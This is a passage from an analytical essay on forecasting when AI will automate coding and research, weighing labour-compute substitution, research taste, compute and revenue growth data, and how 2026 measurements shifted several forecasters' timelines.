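$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

A negative ρ means that the scarcer input limits progress. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a version of Kwa's with equal exponents. If ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour speeds up research only 32-fold, close to the 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. If ρ is −1, the limit is 2-fold. But ten times today's labour speeds up research 3.2-fold if ρ is 0, 2.8-fold if it is −0.2 and 1.8-fold if it is −1, so a mildly negative ρ matters little until AI supplies far more labour than people do. METR reports that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period Kwa's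 model covers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model the two are strong substitutes, and in the other they are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must get bigger as training runs do, and nobody has established whether they must.

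### Separating the inputs

To find out what each input contributes, researchers need cases where one changes and the others don't. A chip shortage would provide such a case, as would a company's decision to move compute from research to customers. Under the four sets of exponents in the table, losing half the experiment compute would slow software progress by 43%, 36%, 24% and 7%, so even a rough measurement of the slowdown would rule out some of the sets. The main weakness of this method is that companies don't move compute at random. If they cut research compute when research is going badly, the loss will look more harmful than it was.

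*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments that retrain a model with one published innovation removed. These experiments separate the effect of new ideas from that of larger training runs, but they don't separate the contribution of researchers from that of experiment compute. Ho would like to see such experiments at larger scales, with post-training and better data included.

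Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents as the extra labour, which also allows larger changes that are easier to detect. Suppose teams differ in speed by an SD of 0.8 in logs. Doubling labour would be expected to speed teams up 1.2x if α is 0.25 and 1.4x if α is 0.5, and telling these apart would take about 170 teams in each group. With ten times the labour, the speed-ups would be 1.8x and 3.2x, and 16 teams in each group would be enough.

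A cheaper option is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the gain from doubling both would exceed the two separate gains multiplied together, the inputs are complements. But answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Forethought cites a survey of five researchers about AI that could replace each of them with 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. On average, they estimated that this would speed up AI progress 5x when asked directly and 14x when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40%. That implies a ζ of about 0.2, while Kwa's ranges imply 0.5 to 0.9.

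### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing and designing experiments and learning from their results. In the AI Futures Model, research progress depends on taste multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments. AI replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own. Before the Automated Coder arrives, AI has better taste than few researchers, so the laboratory's average taste barely rises and progress depends mainly on coding labour and compute. Taste therefore has little effect on when the Automated Coder arrives. Once coding is automated, more coding labour adds less and less because compute limits the number of experiments. Choosing better experiments then becomes the main way to go faster, and AI's taste can keep improving past that of the best people.

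How quickly this happens depends on the taste slope, the number of standard deviations AI's taste moves up the human range for a given growth in effective compute. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by more than 2^β, software progress accelerates even without more chips or coders. This is another reason β matters more after the Automated Coder than before it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that a forthcoming evaluation from P-Zero Research had led Lifland to raise his estimate of the slope from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised his estimate of how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, from 3.7x to 4x. With the higher slope, AI needs about 9% less growth in effective compute to improve by the same amount. The evaluation also influenced Halstead's slope of 2.69, while Kokotajlo left his at 3. The forecasters' slopes still differ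 from one another by more than the 0.2 that the evaluation added to Lifland's.

Preliminary results from P-Zero suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead doesn't use taste to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, but takes these results as a sign that it may come sooner, since taste and coding ability probably improve together.

Judging proposals is harder to test because nobody can look up the right answer. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from cases where experienced AI safety researchers agree about which proposals are better, and it scores models by how often they agree with the researchers. This can show AI catching up with people, but a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how fast papers will gather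 citations. That doesn't require expert judges, but popular papers don't always advance the field. Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about research with people's. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025. A win rate doesn't measure how much faster research would go, which the slope is meant to capture.

### What better figures would be worth

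If the requirement is 6 OOMs away and training compute grows 2.6x a year, the wait is 8.4 years at the low end of Ho's range for software growth (2x a year) and 2.8 years at the high end (50x a year), before any speed-up from AI. In the earlier example, where the gap G and the growth rate g were both uncertain, g accounted for 20% of the variance. With Ho's range it would account for about 42%, though much less for a forecaster who sets the requirement by extrapolating a measured capability trend.

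The central estimates from existing studies vary enough that the log of g has an SD of about 0.28. One more such study with independent errors would remove about 70% of Ho's uncertainty about g, but the real gain would be far smaller because most of these studies rely on the same outside guesses about training compute. The AI companies know their own training compute and could do much better within weeks. They could match an old model's ability using today's methods, then publish only the ratio of the old training compute to the new. That ratio would still leave out ideas that help only at larger scales.

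For most forecasters, a better estimate of β or α would shift the forecast for the Automated Coder by a year or two at most, but it would shift the forecast for what happens after that by much more. Moving β across Kwa's full range changed the wait in the worked example by about three years, but measured growth rates already make the extremes of that range less plausible. A trial with teams would take months because researchers need time to turn experiments into better methods. Only companies can run such a trial with realistic amounts of compute. Outsiders can already rerun published innovations and survey managers, though surveys have so far disagreed by factors of two or three.

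A better measurement of research taste would mostly narrow forecasts of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Outsiders can test public models in weeks, as P-Zero did. Companies have better data in their records of which internal ideas they tried and which worked. A model trained before those results came in could rank the ideas, and the company could then check how much compute the model's choices would have saved.

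## Measuring spending, compute growth and revenue

Compute growth is the easiest of the five candidates for outsiders to track, because chip makers report their sales and anyone can buy satellite images of a data center.

### Counting chips, power and training runs

OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that power ran the equivalent of about 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. The company's reported spending is consistent with these chip estimates. It reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or about $2 an hour for each of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents it had on average, which is a plausible rental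 price.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how its researchers estimate worldwide chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. The uncertainty differs by maker. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000 for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, about 16% either way. For one of Google's own AI chips, the range is 216,000 to 535,000.

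Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also tracks construction through satellite images and building permits, covering 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year), and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3x a year). Computing capacity has grown faster mostly because chips now do more arithmetic per watt.

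Records of individual training runs are the closest match to the inputs that forecasting models use, but developers now publish little about their runs. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x (4x to 6x) | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4x | 2023 to 2025 |
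| Spending on compute, Anthropic and OpenAI | 4x and 3x | To late 2026 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3x | Since August 2024 |
| Computing capacity worldwide | 2.6x | Latest year |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 |

The figure in the last row was roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Quarterly figures are also noisy. Shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

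The table's rates run from 2.5x to 5x because they describe different things, although each is fairly well measured. Frontier companies have been taking a growing share of the world's chips, so their compute has grown faster than the world total. Each company then divides its chips between training, experiments and customers, and outsiders mostly can't see the split. Google's split is especially hard to estimate because it also rents chips out and uses them in other products. Epoch AI can only place its DeepMind laboratory's compute between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

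Measured compute growth also depends on the unit chosen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year in which its raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Running agents also depends on chips' memory and the links between them. The first figure is more useful for forecasting how many AI researchers a company can run, while forecasts of training runs would need something closer to the second.

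### Why the next few years are nearly settled

Companies have already ordered much of the compute they will use before 2029. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's expansion is financed. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's chips. The chips will arrive in about 16 batches, and Anthropic will lease them for five years. Five data center projects borrowed another $15.2 billion. The chip designer Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance more than 20 GW of capacity for AI companies in the same way through 2028.

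OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, and its computing power would grow about 3.5x a year if chips keep improving at the recent rate. The largest sites take almost two years to build from empty land, so companies have to break ground by early 2027 on sites that open at the end of 2028.

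The remaining uncertainty has a small effect on near-term dates. In the earlier worked example, raising compute growth from 2.6x to 3.5x a year shortens a two-year wait by about four months. By comparison, the 80% interval for the arrival of an Automated Coder, estimated from uplift data, was 30 months wide.

A financial shock could still upset these plans. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that the five largest cloud companies together were on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Further growth in that spending would then depend on borrowing. But if lenders became more cautious in 2027, that would mostly affect data centers due to open in 2029 or later.

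### What happens around 2030

Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip makers and builders expand. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth would then require total spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. The economy could afford that only if AI were already making it grow much faster.

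Without such a boom, compute would grow more slowly, but it would still grow because even flat spending adds new and better chips every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) set out three scenarios in which the largest training cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. The lowest and highest differ by 1.5 OOMs, or about 16 months of progress at 1.1 OOMs a year. The $30 billion scenario already looks too low, because Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which once held the size record, cost about $35 billion, though that probably includes the buildings.

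A slowdown matters more the further away the event is. The next table uses the same worked example. In the last column, compute growth drops at the end of 2029 from 2.6x a year to 1.25x, Kwa's eventual rate, and software progress slows with it because researchers have fewer machines for experiments than they otherwise would.

| Distance to the requirement | Wait if compute growth continues | Wait if it drops at the end of 2029 |
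|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 OOMs | 3.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 OOMs | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 8 OOMs | 7.3 years | 13.5 years |

A forecaster who thinks 3 OOMs remain can ignore the question, but for one who thinks 8 remain, the answer determines whether the forecast is early 2034 or mid-2040. All of these estimates leave out AI's help with research, which would shorten the wait.

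### The compute-slowdown study

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. Their equation for software progress is almost the same as Kwa's, except that compute for experiments is the only research input. This assumes that adding people or AI agents without adding compute does not speed up research, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

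When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast, where λ measures the returns to experiment compute. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, and training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, then

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each g is a growth rate. Everything in front of g_compute is constant, so halving compute growth halves the growth of horizons.

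The result depends on γ staying constant as models grow. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share their training methods and differ mainly in compute. One slope fitted both families well. γ was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times. However, the test covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

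One analysis bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, which stay near the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. This delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. The delays are greater for longer horizons and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

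The starting point of these forecasts is now out of date. They assume that horizons double every seven months, which would have brought them to a working week (40 hours) in early 2028 even without a slowdown. METR measured horizons of about that length in November 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months from there, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 and a one-year horizon in the second half of 2028, before growth is likely to slow. If the required horizon is 125 working years, AI would reach it in late 2030, and halving the growth rate from the end of 2029 would delay that by about nine months.

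The researchers also tried adding human labour to the equation, taking its share of research input as 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growth as 1.6x a year. With labour included, halving compute growth cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute, so hiring had supplied only about a ninth of past progress.

That calculation leaves out AI as a source of labour. The table below shows the results of the same equation with faster labour growth and compute growth still halved. The last column uses the lower labour share implied by the worked example's exponents.

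| Growth of research labour per year | Horizon growth compared with the old trend, labour's share 0.67 | The same, labour's share 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (hiring alone) | 56% | 52% |
| 3x | 71% | 59% |
| 5x | 83% | 64% |
| 10x | 100% | 71% |

If labour's share is 0.67, AI that multiplied research labour tenfold every year would cancel the slowdown. But AI workers also run on chips, so a compute slowdown would limit their numbers, and the true offset is probably smaller than these figures. How much a compute slowdown would delay AI therefore depends largely on labour's share, which the historical data cannot determine precisely.

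### Revenue as an anchor

Unlike compute growth, which measures an input to AI, revenue measures what customers will pay for the result. AI Futures Project uses the leading AI company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) as one of its three anchors for the Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier gains about 15 points a year, so this trend implies tenfold annual growth. The forecasters expect that pace to fall soon and use 5x to 7x as their median for current annual growth.

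They link revenue to capability rather than to the date so that a slowdown in data center construction, or a speed-up from AI research, affects the forecast. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and that it may not keep rising exponentially with capability.

The anchor then needs a guess at the leading company's revenue when it would rather lose its engineers than its AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at a reported $65 billion at the end of July. The table shows how long after that date revenue would reach each of four possible levels.

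| Revenue at Automated Coder | Growing 3x a year | 5x | 7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 1.4 years | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| $1 trillion | 2.5 years | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| $3 trillion | 3.5 years | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| $10 trillion | 4.6 years | 3.1 | 2.6 |

There are reasons for both ends of that range. A company short of chips might keep an Automated Coder for its own research, so its sales could be fairly low when the milestone arrives. But AI that can replace software engineers can probably do a lot of other office work too, and revenue of $1 trillion would be only about 2% of what the world pays its workers.

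Growth has also been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that the latest surge may have happened because coding agents became widely useful around the end of 2025. ChatGPT's launch similarly raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth slowed to 3x in 2024. If revenue jumps each time AI becomes useful for a new kind of work, a smooth curve fitted to a capability index will be too low after some jumps and too high before others.

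### How accounting rules change the trend

When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes this difference as the main obstacle to comparing the two companies' revenue. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's annualised revenue could be $50 billion under its own rule and $70 billion under Anthropic's.

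On its usual basis, OpenAI's revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to $50 billion at the end of November 2026, a rate of 2.9x a year. Using the example's $70 billion as the endpoint would mix the two rules and make revenue appear to have grown 3.8x a year. A company starting from $65 billion would reach a $1 trillion threshold about six months sooner growing at 3.8x a year than at 2.9x.

Using the more generous rule throughout would make the figures consistent, but the growth rate could still depend on the choice of rule if partners' share of sales changed. If a company sold $15 billion directly and $1 billion through partners one year, then $45 billion and $25 billion the next, its full sales would have grown 4.4x. If its own rule counted only a 20% cut of partner sales, its revenue would have grown 3.3x. Both figures are correct, but only one can be counted the same way as the revenue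 level the forecaster has in mind for an Automated Coder.

The anchor follows whichever company leads, so Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in 2026 adds another break to the series, because the two companies use different accounting rules. At the example's ratio of $70 billion to $50 billion, Anthropic's $65 billion would be about $46 billion under OpenAI's rules, not far above the $40 billion that OpenAI reported in August.

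Annualised revenue is partly a projection. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI calculates it by adding income from current subscriptions to a forecast of a year's usage based on recent months. By that measure, its revenue barely changed between the end of September and the end of November, after growing 50% between the second and third quarters.

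*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the pause to the reception of a new model. Two months of data from one company are too little to establish the trend, but they show that customers' spending can stay flat while a company's models improve. OpenAI also says its advertising business is growing quickly, but advertising revenue is weak evidence of how well AI writes code.

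### What better data could still settle

Most of the narrowing from compute data has already happened, and quarterly updates will mainly confirm that construction is on schedule. Forecasters still lack figures for how each company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. The companies know these figures exactly and could publish them as percentages.

The larger uncertainty is whether growth slows around 2030. A forecaster might give even odds to the two columns of the slowdown table and an 80% chance that the remaining distance is between 3.2 and 11.4 OOMs. Learning which column is right would then remove roughly 8% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait, and would improve only forecasts beyond 2029. Satellite images and permits should reveal most of the capacity for 2029 by the end of 2027, but capacity for 2031 depends on investment decisions that nobody has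 made.

A forecaster using the revenue anchor might put revenue at between $300 billion and $10 trillion when Automated Coder arrives, and growth until then at between 3x and 12x a year (both 80% ranges). The revenue level then accounts for about 58% of the variance in the wait for Automated Coder, growth for 36%, and their interaction for the rest. Errors in measuring today's revenue matter little, since counting $50 billion as $70 billion shifts the wait by about two and a half months at 5x growth. Anthropic became a public company in November and will have to publish regular accounts. A year of accounts on one consistent basis would give a much better estimate of the growth rate.

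Forecasters can't learn the revenue threshold from accounts in advance, but they can infer it from another anchor. On Kokotajlo's medians, coding uplift takes 21 months to reach 20x, and revenue growing 5x to 7x a year from $65 billion would by then be $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. However, a threshold chosen this way depends on the uplift forecast, so the revenue anchor no longer provides a separate check.

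## Whether the measurements can arrive in time

Forecasters won't have a full year of Anthropic's accounts as a public company until late 2027. As of August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder is November 2027, so a measurement that takes a year can lose much of its value.

How much value a study loses by reporting late depends on the forecaster. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland each gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder. Straight lines between those dates give a rough chance that one arrives before a study starting in January 2027 can report, assuming none has arrived before the study starts.

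| Length of the study | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 10% | Under 10% |
| 1 year | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 years | 65% | 45% | 30% |

These figures are probably lower than the three would give now. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

### How long it takes to measure a trend

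Suppose someone measures a steadily doubling quantity, such as u − 1 (the part of uplift that AI adds), five times at even intervals over W years. Each reading has an error with an SD of 0.5 doublings. That is a good reading by present standards. At a true uplift of 2x, it would usually fall between 1.7x and 2.4x, and METR's time horizon for GPT-5 has about the same error. The error on the fitted rate, in doublings a year, is

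$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}} = \frac{0.5}{0.79\,W} \approx \frac{0.63}{W}$$

where the t's are the dates of the readings. If the true doubling time is 5 months, the rate is 2.4 doublings a year. The table shows the range within one standard error of the truth, and what it implies for the wait from an uplift of 2x to one of 20x, which is really 21 months.

| Span of the readings | Error on the rate | Estimated doubling time | Estimated wait |
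|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.26 a year | 3.3 to 10.6 months | 14 to 45 months |
| 1 year | 0.63 a year | 4.0 to 6.8 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2 years | 0.32 a year | 4.4 to 5.8 months | 19 to 24 months |

About a third of the time, the estimate would fall outside even these ranges. After two years of readings, the forecaster would know the wait to within about three months, but the 21 months would already have passed.

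Adding readings reduces the error much less than lengthening the span they cover. Over one year, the error would be 0.71 with two readings, one at each end, 0.63 with five, and 0.50 with ten. A company that can run two good trials should therefore space them as far apart as it can.

Testing old models alongside new ones covers a long span of release dates without waiting for future models. Five models released over the past 18 months would give a range of 4.3 to 6.1 months. But older models helped less, so measuring their uplift takes more people. At an uplift of 1.25x, keeping the error in u − 1 to half a doubling requires measuring u to within about 7%. If people's speeds vary as much as in the earlier trial calculation, that takes about 260 people in each group, compared with 43 at an uplift of 2x.

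### Why new data can widen a forecast

A reader asked AI Futures Project how much a year of data should reduce the uncertainty. One of the forecasters replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. If progress looks slower than expected, the forecast spreads over more years, and the forecasters expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly in those years.

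In the earlier example of a compute slowdown at the end of 2029, increasing the distance by a third lengthens the wait by 48% if the distance goes from 3 OOMs to 4, and by 63% if it goes from 6 to 8. Evidence that moves a forecaster from the shorter distances to the longer ones therefore widens the forecast of the wait, even on a log scale, although the forecaster is no less sure of the distance in proportional terms.

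A forecast date can move back simply because the event has not happened yet. On the straight-line reading of Kokotajlo's August forecast, the median wait for an Automated Coder is about 14 months as of January 2027. If none has arrived by January 2028, and nothing else has changed, the same forecast gives a median of about June 2029, 17 months away.

### What the data of 2026 did to the forecasts

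Lifland's published ranges allow a direct comparison. The December 2025 figures come from AI Futures Project.

| Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 80% interval shrank by a quarter, from 57 years in December to 43 in August, but it got slightly wider in proportion to the time left. Counted from the date of each forecast, it ran from 1.5 to 59 years in December and from about 0.8 to 44 years in August. The late end was therefore 39 times the early end in December and more than 50 times in August. The clearest narrowing was in the gap between the early end and the median, which fell from five years to two and a half.

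Kokotajlo's forecast narrowed more. His December median was late 2029, and by August he gave only a 10% chance to dates after April 2030. In December he had widened his model's output in both directions, but in August he said his own forecast was slightly more confident than the model's.

He also wrote down in December what would change his mind. He thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, but METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is a little shorter than the roughly four months he saw then. He would treat revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines. Combined revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached 3.5x by about the end of August.

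The data did not bring the two forecasters together. Their medians were about two and a half years apart in December and just over two years apart in August, but the ratio of the longer wait until the median date to the shorter one grew from about 1.7 to 2.7.

In April, Lifland broke down the gap between the two forecasts in a reply published by AI Futures Project. Changing the doubling time in Kokotajlo's model from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Also changing the required time horizon from 1 year to Lifland's 125 years moved it to December 2029, within a month of Lifland's own result. The doubling time, which METR measures, therefore accounted for 4 months of the gap, and the required time horizon, which is a judgment about what an Automated Coder needs, accounted for 14.

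Changes to a model can also shift a forecast more than new data does. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's past medians for when AI will match top experts. The median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November 2025, mainly because of corrections to the old model and early results from the new one. A forecast interval that leaves out possible errors in the model's equations will be too narrow, and Lifland adds time for such errors by hand.

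### One speed-up, two explanations

METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic changed the forecasts again in November. That month, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of short posts, offered another explanation for the acceleration. The slope of the capability trend roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's models in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were too weak at the time, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

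If nostalgebraist is right, progress at Anthropic should continue at its new pace without accelerating much further. If AI is causing the speed-up, and METR guessed that it accounts for about 80% of it, progress should keep accelerating. On METR's chart, Anthropic's models are gaining about 29 points a year. If readings scatter around the trend by 2 points, five readings over six months can estimate that rate only to within about 5 points a year, so a rise from 29 to 34 would be no bigger than the error.

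Mixtures of the two explanations are even harder to separate. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63x the earlier slope, also fits the data well. METR argues against a jump alone in its assessment, but outsiders cannot properly compare the explanations without the redacted data.

### Three anchors that gave similar dates

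Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave "basically the same answer, independently" in August. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the dates, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

However, the anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The same projection of compute, staff and software progress turns all three requirements into dates, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as the common scale. Halstead calls the input series "somewhat rough" and says that nobody has updated them since December 2025. If the requirement is 19 index points away and the frontier gains 15 a year, the wait is 15 months. If growth slows to 10 points a year, all three anchors move to 23 months and still agree.

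The three methods also agree more closely than independent methods should. A reader of the August update quoted AI Futures Project's range for the uplift anchor with Kokotajlo's inputs: a 10% chance by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The 10% and 90% dates are roughly 3 and 57 months after the update. If three independent methods each had errors that large, the longest of their central estimates of the wait would typically be about seven times the shortest. Either the ranges are too wide, or the same beliefs shaped all three sets of guesses.

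The second explanation seems more likely. The forecasters admit in AI Futures Project's account that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift to five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of averaging the anchors. If half the variance in each anchor's error is common to all three, averaging reduces the SD by 18%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The agreement still shows that Kokotajlo's thresholds are consistent, since a one-year time horizon, an uplift of 20x and his revenue figure all correspond to roughly the same AI. However, that AI could fall short of an Automated Coder.

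### No past to test against

Forecasters would normally check a model by running it on old data. Kwa, in his note for METR, thinks this is probably not feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. In his formula with a labour exponent of 0.25, automating 5% of tasks raises research output by 1.3%, and automating 20% raises it by 6%. Estimates of software progress differ by factors of two or more, so effects this small could not be detected. Old data can test the compute projections, but they contain almost no evidence of the feedback loop.

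The best substitute so far is to grade a dated prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the scenario they had published in April 2025, and found progress on its quantitative measures running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. Their conversion to a date stretches the time from the scenario's start to its coding milestone, from early 2025 to the start of 2027:

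$$\text{date} = 2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

A pace of 75% gives mid-2027, which Kokotajlo counted as another method that agreed with the three anchors. But the February figures ran from 58%, which gives April 2028, to 84%, which gives about May 2027, depending on whether the graders averaged by category or by individual prediction. One of the measures was how much the public worries about AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland later wondered whether to drop it, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

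Grading also covers only the part of the scenario that has already happened, before AI was doing most of the research. In August, uplift was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it. Slower-than-predicted progress in 2025 was therefore weak evidence of how strong the loop would be a year later.

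Cotra graded a different set of predictions in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Milestones in areas such as mathematics and games were arriving 30% to 50% faster than the January forecasts, while AI remained far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra did not shorten the larger forecasts by the same proportion, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

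### What companies keep private and what the economy shows late

AI companies already have much of the evidence that could arrive in time. Even forecasters who publish their reasoning rely on some of it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and his August estimate of uplift drew on a private estimate from Greenblatt. Readers cannot check the basis for that uplift estimate.

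Outsiders also see each model late. For Mythos Preview the delay was six weeks, or about 0.4 doublings of the time horizon at the current pace. A constant delay shifts the level of the trend but doesn't change its slope. But if the delay grew from one month to four over a year, outsiders would see only nine months of progress in twelve, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.8. Companies might well hold models back longer as they become more dangerous or more useful for research, and public data would then show a slowdown while research was speeding up.

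Time horizons may also become unmeasurable when they matter most. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would have practically given up measuring them by 2027, so nobody could tell steady growth from a sudden jump. METR's November tests have postponed that problem.

Some readers of the August update wanted forecasts of things anyone can check, such as US unemployment or Anthropic's quarterly revenue. These are public and hard to fake, but they lag capability. Davidson's definition of an automatable task allows a company a year to reorganize its work around AI. If an economic indicator lags by a year, and u − 1 doubles every five months, the indicator would reflect an uplift of about 4.6x on the day coding uplift reaches 20x. A forecaster who relied on it would think 20x was still about a year away.

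People will also disagree about when an Automated Coder has arrived. The definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, a choice no company expects to face. One reader told AI Futures Project that even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. The forecasters accepted the criticism but had found no better definition. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its engineers' salaries, which accountants could observe.

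### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters made this explicit only in August. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates accounted for government intervention, but some of the forecasters were leaving it out. A little of the shift between December and August may therefore come from clarifying the definition, though how much is unknown.

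Better measurements narrow only the forecast that assumes no slowdown. Someone who gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance that governments or companies impose a slowdown that delays it past that date, should give 37.5% overall. Perfect knowledge of uplift would leave the 25% unchanged, or might raise it, since alarming measurements are a reason to slow down. If such a slowdown happens and the date passes without an Automated Coder, the outcome won't show whether the technical forecast was right.

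### What no earlier measurement can settle

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, as Kwa's curve assumes. In an alternative case, AI can't automate a small share of research tasks until much later, while the rest follow the curve. The table shows the uplift in both cases at three points along the curve, calculated with Kwa's formula.

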